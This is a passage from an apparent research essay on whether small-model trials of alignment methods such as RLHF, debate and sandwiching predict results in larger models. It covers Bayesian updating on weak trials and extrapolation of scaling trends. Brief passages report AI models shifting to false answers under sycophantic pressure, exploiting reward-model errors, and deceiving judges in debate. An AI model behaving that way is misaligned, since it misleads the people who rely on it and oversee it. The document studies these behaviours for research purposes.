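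Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. Progress looked smooth when they scored answers by the number of wrong tokens. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the pass-or-fail score. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two pass-or-fail measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps. BIG-Bench also has about 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 model families, or about 88,000 combinations, so a few jumps could appear by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that all emergent abilities are illusions.

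Some sudden jumps in performance still appear when it is measured on a continuous scale. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of between 300M and 32B parameters. On two sets of exam questions, the models did no better than guessing until their average prediction error in pretraining fell below about 2.2. The probability they gave the right answer, which is a continuous measure, began to rise at the same point. Models with the same prediction error did about equally well whatever their size, so a small model with a lot of pretraining may be a better guide to larger models than its parameter count suggests.

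The random starting point of training can also affect the result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers fell into two groups, good and bad, depending on their starting point, and the groups remained under a continuous measure. A researcher who trains only one small model might therefore get a bad one. Two surveys, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), conclude that the choice of measure explains some jumps but not all.

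The sycophancy experiments by De Marez and colleagues provide a real example of progress that a pass-or-fail score hid. They measured how strongly a model favored the truth as

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer).

A model changes its answer when pressure pushes S below zero. Among models without instruction tuning, the share of answers that changed showed no significant trend with size. But when the researchers compared the smallest and largest models in each family on the same items, the larger one had the higher S under pressure 81% of the time. Larger models tended to favor the true answer more strongly, but this only modestly reduced the number of changed answers.

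Pass-or-fail scoring probably also exaggerated the failure of small models in the offensive-word test by Scheurer and colleagues. It is a less plausible explanation when a method lowers small models' scores. Pass-or-fail scoring can miss a small improvement in every answer, but the score drops only if some answers get worse. The harm that instruction tuning did to small models, for example, was therefore probably real.

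### How clean are the comparisons?

In nine of the cases below, researchers used the same method and task at every size, so the results can show how the method's effect changes with size. Results from small models understated how well the method worked at larger sizes in five of the nine cases and overstated it in four. We can't treat five in nine as an error rate, because researchers didn't choose these methods at random and several results come from the same study. But the four overestimates are enough to reject a general rule that alignment methods do better at scale than small trials suggest.

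| Case | Comparison | The small trial was |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF's effect on general tests (Bai, Jones and colleagues) | Same method and task across sizes | Too pessimistic |
| Instruction tuning on new tasks (Wei, Bosma and colleagues) | Same method and task across sizes | Too pessimistic |
| Avoiding gendered pronouns on request (Ganguli and colleagues) | Same method and task across sizes | Too pessimistic |
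| Training against sycophancy, absurd sums (Wei, Huang and colleagues) | Same method and task across sizes | Too pessimistic |
| Instruction tuning and factual sycophancy (De Marez and colleagues) | Same task across sizes, though developers' tuning differs | Usually too pessimistic |
| Rewarding a student's confidence, language tasks (Burns and colleagues) | Same method and task across sizes | Too pessimistic |
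| RLHF's effect on tests with written answers (Ouyang and colleagues) | Same method and task across sizes | Too optimistic |
| RLHF's gains in reasoning (Hou and colleagues) | Same method and task across sizes | Too optimistic |
| Criticism before revising harmful answers (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues) | Same method and task across sizes | Too optimistic |
| Learning chess from a weak supervisor (Burns and colleagues) | Same method and task across sizes | Too optimistic |
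| Summaries in 2019 and 2020 (Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues) | Same task, changed procedure | Too pessimistic, for unclear reasons |
| Debates about stories (Parrish and colleagues, Michael and colleagues) | Same task, changed procedure | Perhaps too pessimistic, but not because of model size |
| Preference learning, from Atari to instructions (Christiano and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues) | Different tasks | Impossible to say without a common unit |
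| Debate, from digits to text (Irving and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues) | Different tasks | Perhaps too optimistic |
| RLHF and human approval (Wen and colleagues) | One model size | Impossible to say |

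## When should a weak small trial count against a method?

A weak result in a small trial is strong evidence against a method only if a method that works in large models would probably have done well in the small trial too. Not all small trials meet this condition.

### Updating on a weak result

Suppose a new method has a 30% chance of working in large models. If it won't work, a small trial gives a weak result 95% of the time and a good result by luck the other 5%. If it will work, the small trial still gives a weak result 60% of the time, because the small model often lacks an ability the method needs.

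Of 1,000 methods like this, 300 would work in large models, and 180 of those would look weak in a small trial. Of the 700 that wouldn't work, 665 would look weak. So 180 of the 845 weak-looking methods would work. A weak result therefore lowers the chance of success from 30% to about 21%, which is hardly a reason to drop the method.

Now suppose the small model has the abilities the method needs, so that a method which will work gives a weak trial only 10% of the time. Then only 30 of 695 weak-looking methods would work, or about 4%. In general,

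P(works | weak trial) = p × w / (p × w + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the chance of success before the trial, w is the chance of a weak trial if the method will work, and f is the chance of a weak trial if it won't.

| w, with p = 30% and f = 95% | Chance that the method works after a weak trial |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 95% | 30% |

Nobody can look up how often small trials miss methods that work. The known cases of underrated methods are a poor guide to that rate, since researchers retest only some methods and publish only some of the results. It is more useful to ask what could have made a particular trial miss a method that works.

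A small trial may fail because the model lacks an ability the method needs, and researchers can often test for that ability separately. In the offensive-word test, 1.3B models almost never followed written feedback, so a weak result from a feedback method in one of those models would have been little evidence against the method. Before a debate trial, researchers could check whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers, as Elasky and colleagues did.

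A small trial can also fail because of bad training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with many randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. At 4M parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134M. Four random tries would therefore have a 28% chance of finding a good setting at 4M and a 73% chance at 134M. The smaller model would need 16 tries to reach 73%. These figures are for pretraining, but if a researcher tries an alignment method once in a small model, with settings borrowed from another project, a weak result may well reflect the settings more than the method.

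Repeating a weak trial adds less evidence than it seems to. If the two trials were independent, a second weak result would lower the 21% chance to about 15%. But if the first trial failed because the model couldn't follow feedback, another trial with the same model will fail for the same reason, and the chance should stay near 21%. We learn more from a second trial if it removes the suspected cause of the first failure.

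### Paying for a larger trial

A larger trial is worth running if

p × V > C,

where p is now the updated chance that the method works, V is the value of finding out that it does, and C is the cost of the trial. This assumes that the larger trial gives a clear answer. At 21%, the method has to be worth at least 4.7 times the cost of testing it, and at 4%, at least 23 times.

A weak result can be a good reason to move a method down the list even when it isn't a good reason to abandon it, because the same money could pay for a large trial of another method. If an untried method has the same value and cost, its chance of success is still 30%, so it is the better candidate.

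Alignment research has different costs from pretraining research. Lourie and colleagues point out that when data grows in proportion to the model, the computing needed for pretraining grows with the square of model size, so one 1B run uses as much computing as 1,024 runs at 34M. Researchers testing an alignment method usually start from models that someone else has already pretrained. Their main expense may be human labels, which cost the same whatever the model's size and can often be reused. Stiennon and colleagues trained their 1.3B and 6.7B models on the same human comparisons, so testing the second size needed more computing but no new training labels.

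### Trends across sizes

A single small score can't show whether a method improves as models grow. Suppose two methods get these scores:

| | 0.1B | 1B | 10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Method B | 50 | 55 | 60 |

A trial at any one of these sizes would favour A, but B gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in size, while A gains 2. The gap therefore shrinks by 3 points each time, and at 10B it is 4 points. If both trends continue, B will catch up at 10B × 10^(4/3), or about 215B.

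This forecast is fragile because the three scores don't rule out smaller gains for B at larger sizes. If B gains only 3 points per tenfold increase beyond 10 billion parameters, it closes the gap by 1 point each time and needs four more tenfold increases to catch up, which moves the crossing to 100 trillion parameters.

Noise in the scores has a similar effect. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the estimate that B catches up by 3 points per tenfold increase also has a standard error of 1 point. With the average gap held fixed, the crossing is at about 56B if B catches up by 4 points per tenfold increase, and at about 3.2 trillion if it catches up by 2.

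The extrapolation is good enough to justify a trial at 100 billion parameters, but not to justify choosing B for a model with a trillion. The trial would be useful because the two forecasts differ at that size. B should be 1 point behind if its trend holds and 3 points behind if it has slowed. The trial would need several runs or a longer test, because the gap between two scores with standard errors of 1 point has a standard error of about 1.4.

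Researchers usually test extrapolations over much smaller increases in scale than in this example. Lourie and colleagues fitted trends to models of up to 34M parameters and tested them at 268M, about eight times larger. When they extended the trends further, estimates from separate samples of runs diverged widely. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted models of 0.5B to 32B on mathematical reasoning and extrapolated to 72B, just over twice the largest fitted size.

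Lourie and colleagues also give a real example of lines that may or may not cross. Language models contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a manageable range. Designers can put these layers before or after the main computation in each block, and the field took nearly three years to settle on putting them before. In the new experiments, this newer design did better at the sizes tested. Predictions for larger models depend on what is assumed about the error that remains however large the model gets. If each design has its own minimum error, the fitted lines cross and the older design, with the layers after the computation, eventually does better, but if both have the same minimum, the lines don't cross. Lourie and colleagues preferred the newer design because it did better near the data and was easier to tune.

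### A crossing in preference training

The example closest to alignment research is *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), which compares ways of training Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. Two of the methods, DPO and SimPO, learn from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by how much more likely it has become than it was in the starting model, while SimPO ignores the starting model and uses the answer's average probability per token. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

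| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| DPO's lead | 7.9 | 10.4 | 7.5 | −2.0 |

SimPO was well behind DPO at the three smaller sizes and slightly ahead at the largest. The first three results gave little reason to expect this, because DPO's lead didn't shrink steadily. Testing several sizes is better than testing one, but it can still miss a reversal at a larger size.

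The reversal could be luck, however, because the 2-point difference at 7B has a standard error of about 1.4 points on a test of 1,319 problems. It may also reflect the scoring, which was strict about format. The 3B starting model solved 10.7% of the problems under the strict rule for finding its answer, but 62.9% under a more lenient one. At 7B, SimPO scored 9.4 points higher than a model trained on example answers under the strict rule, but less than a point higher under the lenient rule (80.9% against 80.3%), based on Li's figures. SimPO seems to have been best at 7B largely because it produced answers in the expected format.

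Li also trained the 7B model by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Using this method instead of full training made little difference at 3B, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal, but Li lacked the resources to check by training the 7B model in full.

### Fast starts and low ceilings

A method can also change places with another as training gets longer, with the model's size fixed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, mainly with an 8B model. They fitted the share of problems solved after an amount of computing C as

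R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling that the method approaches, C_mid is the computing at which it has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply it rises.

Suppose two methods start from zero, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 hours of computing. The second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 3,000 hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours, the first method leads by 25% to 15%, so a trial that short would favor it. But the two are tied at 45% after 9,000 hours, and after 100,000 hours the second leads by 58% to 50%.

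Khatri and colleagues found the same pattern in real training procedures. They also found that, for stable procedures, early results could predict later ones. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run closely matched its results up to 100,000. But their fits improved when they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so a trial shorter than that would have been little use even with the right formula. Their rewards came from problems with checkable answers. A reward model trained on human judgments might not produce such regular curves, because models can exploit its errors.

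### How often small runs pick the winner

Researchers have measured the reliability of small runs most thoroughly for choosing pretraining data. These studies don't test alignment methods, but they can show how often small comparisons are wrong, because they include enough of them to count the mistakes.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, on 25 collections of text. For each pair of collections, they then checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1B model. At 150M parameters, it did for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so the small-model results were wrong for about 60 pairs.

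If small trials of alignment methods were as reliable as those of the 25 collections, a method that will work would have a weak trial 20% of the time, and one that won't would have a weak trial 80% of the time. A weak trial would then lower a method's chance of working from 30% to about 10%. There is no evidence that alignment trials are this reliable. The 25 collections all train a model to predict text, so none of them depends on an ability that only larger models have, as an alignment method might.

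Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small models, and none led to better decisions than ranking the collections at one size with the same amount of computing. A ranking at one size can't predict when two collections will swap places at a larger size. The researchers saw such swaps often, though it was hard to tell real ones from noise. Extrapolation can predict swaps in principle, but it has to estimate trends from noisy scores, and the resulting errors apparently cancelled out the benefit. So the case for testing several sizes is strongest when there is a specific reason to expect a method's effect to change with size, such as when the method needs the model to follow instructions or criticise answers.

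How well small models predicted the winner depended heavily on the test. On easy school science questions, they predicted it with a tiny fraction of the computing, but on one set of yes-or-no questions, their predictions were barely better than guessing until the computing was close to that of the full 1B run. Two programming tests were too hard for the small models, but replacing the pass-or-fail score with the probability given to the correct answer raised the rate of correct decisions from about chance to 80%. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests.

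Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, criticise this kind of study for using the same training settings with every collection. Developers tune a large model's settings to suit its data, so what matters is which data would be best after tuning. In one comparison with a 125M model, slightly increasing the learning rate changed which of two collections gave better results.

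They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in error on the test text is roughly

−η × (agreement) + (η²/2) × (curvature).

The agreement term measures how closely the direction that reduces error on the training text matches the direction that reduces it on the test text. The curvature term measures how much the step overshoots. Dividing the learning rate η by 10 divides the agreement term by 10 and the curvature term by 100, so at very low learning rates the ranking depends almost entirely on agreement.

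Wang and colleagues ranked 23 collections of training data using small models and compared the results with a larger model whose settings they had tuned separately for each collection. The rank correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at much lower ones. A very low learning rate makes the small model worse, so the best small trial for choosing between options may not be the one with the highest scores. Nobody has shown that lowering the learning rate also makes small trials of alignment methods more reliable, and too low a rate might stop the method from having any effect.

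### Disagreement about small models

Lourie and colleagues are the most optimistic about small models. They blame poor tuning for the widespread belief that conclusions from small models don't transfer, and found regular trends down to 4M parameters when they tried enough settings. The trend was invisible with 4 or 16 settings per size, clear with 64, and accurate with 256.

Lourie and colleagues are optimistic about small experiments only when researchers change the model and keep the pretraining data fixed. Models with the same pretraining error then have about the same abilities, so researchers can compare errors and ignore harder tests. They say that changing the data breaks this link and limits how well small experiments predict large ones. Most alignment methods train on new data and aim to change behaviour, so careful tuning is probably not enough to make small trials of them reliable.

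An earlier study led by Lourie, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), reached much more pessimistic conclusions about particular abilities. It found that, more often than not, performance on a task followed no predictable trend, and that a trend in one setting didn't guarantee a trend in another. It concluded that researchers must check for a trend in their own setting before relying on it.

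Alignment and reinforcement learning researchers have warned about different mistakes. Bai, Jones and colleagues warned that small models could make RLHF look more harmful than it is, while Khatri and colleagues warn that short trials can make a method look better than it is. Li argues that a comparison at one size can't detect whether the result reverses at another, however many runs it includes. None of these researchers recommends ignoring small trials. Khatri and colleagues used runs that needed less compute to choose the parts of the procedure that they then tested at full length.

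### People as stand-ins for future models

If today's models lack an ability that a method needs, people who have it can sometimes take their place in a trial. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed this for debate, because AI systems couldn't yet debate usefully in ordinary language and testing them would have shown only that they were bad at it. The paper suggested using two human debaters and a human judge to find out whether people can tell who is right when both sides argue well.

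In one small trial of debate, two people argued about whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could describe the picture and draw rectangles on it, and each could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won in informal play, by narrowing the disagreement until a single pixel could settle it. But Irving and Askell didn't trust the result, because a judge could have asked both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for a person inventing one, but an AI debater might invent details just as easily.

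A small trial of debate is a fair test only if the researchers know the right answer, the judge doesn't, and the wrong answer is plausible. Neither debater should be able to prove their case in full within the debate, but the judge must be able to check some facts. The debaters also need practice at winning, because inexperienced liars can make debate look better than it is. Even experts may have practised only telling the truth about their subject.

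A failed trial with skilled people is harder to blame on weak models. The null results of Parrish and colleagues, for example, suggested a problem with the debate format. Trials with people can also reveal dangers that current models are too weak to show. Human consultants, for instance, deceived judges more often than GPT-4 did.

A success with people is more ambiguous. It shows that the procedure can work with debaters of roughly human ability, but not that training will produce debaters who behave that way. Irving and Askell also suspected that debate might help judges above some level of ability and amplify the errors of those below it. If so, results with careful, selected judges might not hold for ordinary ones. Experiments with human stand-ins also can't show how many comparisons a reward model needs, or whether RLHF damages a model's other skills.

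A related design, called sandwiching, keeps the AI model but changes who supervises it. Researchers choose a task at which the model is potentially better than one group of people but worse than experts. The first group supervises the model using the method under test, and the experts only check the result. For example, people who can't program might try to get correct programs from a coding model, with programmers marking the final work. This imitates a future in which a model knows more than anyone supervising it, while letting researchers find out who was right. Debates about a story that the judge can't read have the same structure, since anyone who reads the story can check the answer.

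The experts have to stay out of the training, or the trial no longer shows what the less informed group could achieve without them. Sandwiching may also be very hard. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants often produce a worse contract than one person who understands both, even though people have had centuries to solve this. On moral questions, the two groups may differ in values as well as knowledge, in which case matching the experts isn't clearly a success.

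### "It needs scale"

The main objection to being lenient with weak small trials is that researchers can respond to every failure by saying the method needs a larger model. If no result counts against a method, they can go on spending money on it indefinitely.

In the worked example, the excuse amounts to raising w to 95%, so that a method that will work looks weak as often as one that won't. Both kinds of method then look good 5% of the time, so the chance of success stays at 30% whether the trial result is weak or good. People who dismiss every weak small trial for this reason therefore can't treat a promising one as support for a method.

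Supporters can answer the objection by naming, before the next trial, the ability the small model lacked, the size at which they expect it to appear, and the result that would make them stop. For a method based on written feedback, they might say that the 1.3B model couldn't follow feedback, and predict that a model of about 50B parameters will pass at least 30% of the offensive-word test. They might also agree to drop the method if a model reaches 30% but people prefer its revisions to the originals less than 55% of the time. With 400 comparisons, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so a useless method would rarely reach 55% by luck.

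If the larger model has the ability that the 1.3B model lacked, the second trial is much more informative than the first. The weak result at 1.3B lowered the method's chance of success from 30% to 21%. In the larger model, a method that works should look weak only about 10% of the time, so another weak result would lower the chance from 21% to about 3%. A third trial would then be justified only if a working method were worth more than 30 times the cost of the trial.

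If the larger model fails the ability test, the trial still provides little evidence about the method, but the supporters' prediction was wrong, and they should have to explain why before naming a larger size. Basing the decision to drop the method on the ability itself is safer than basing it on size, because better training can quickly change the size at which an ability appears, as it did for avoiding gendered pronouns on request. The predicted size then mainly limits how much the supporters can spend while waiting for the ability to appear.

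Some methods don't allow such a clear commitment. Wei, Bosma and colleagues found that instruction tuning harmed their smaller models and blamed limited capacity, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it isn't obvious how anyone could have measured spare capacity beforehand. Supporters of such a method can still predict how its effect will change over the next one or two model sizes and agree to stop if the prediction fails.
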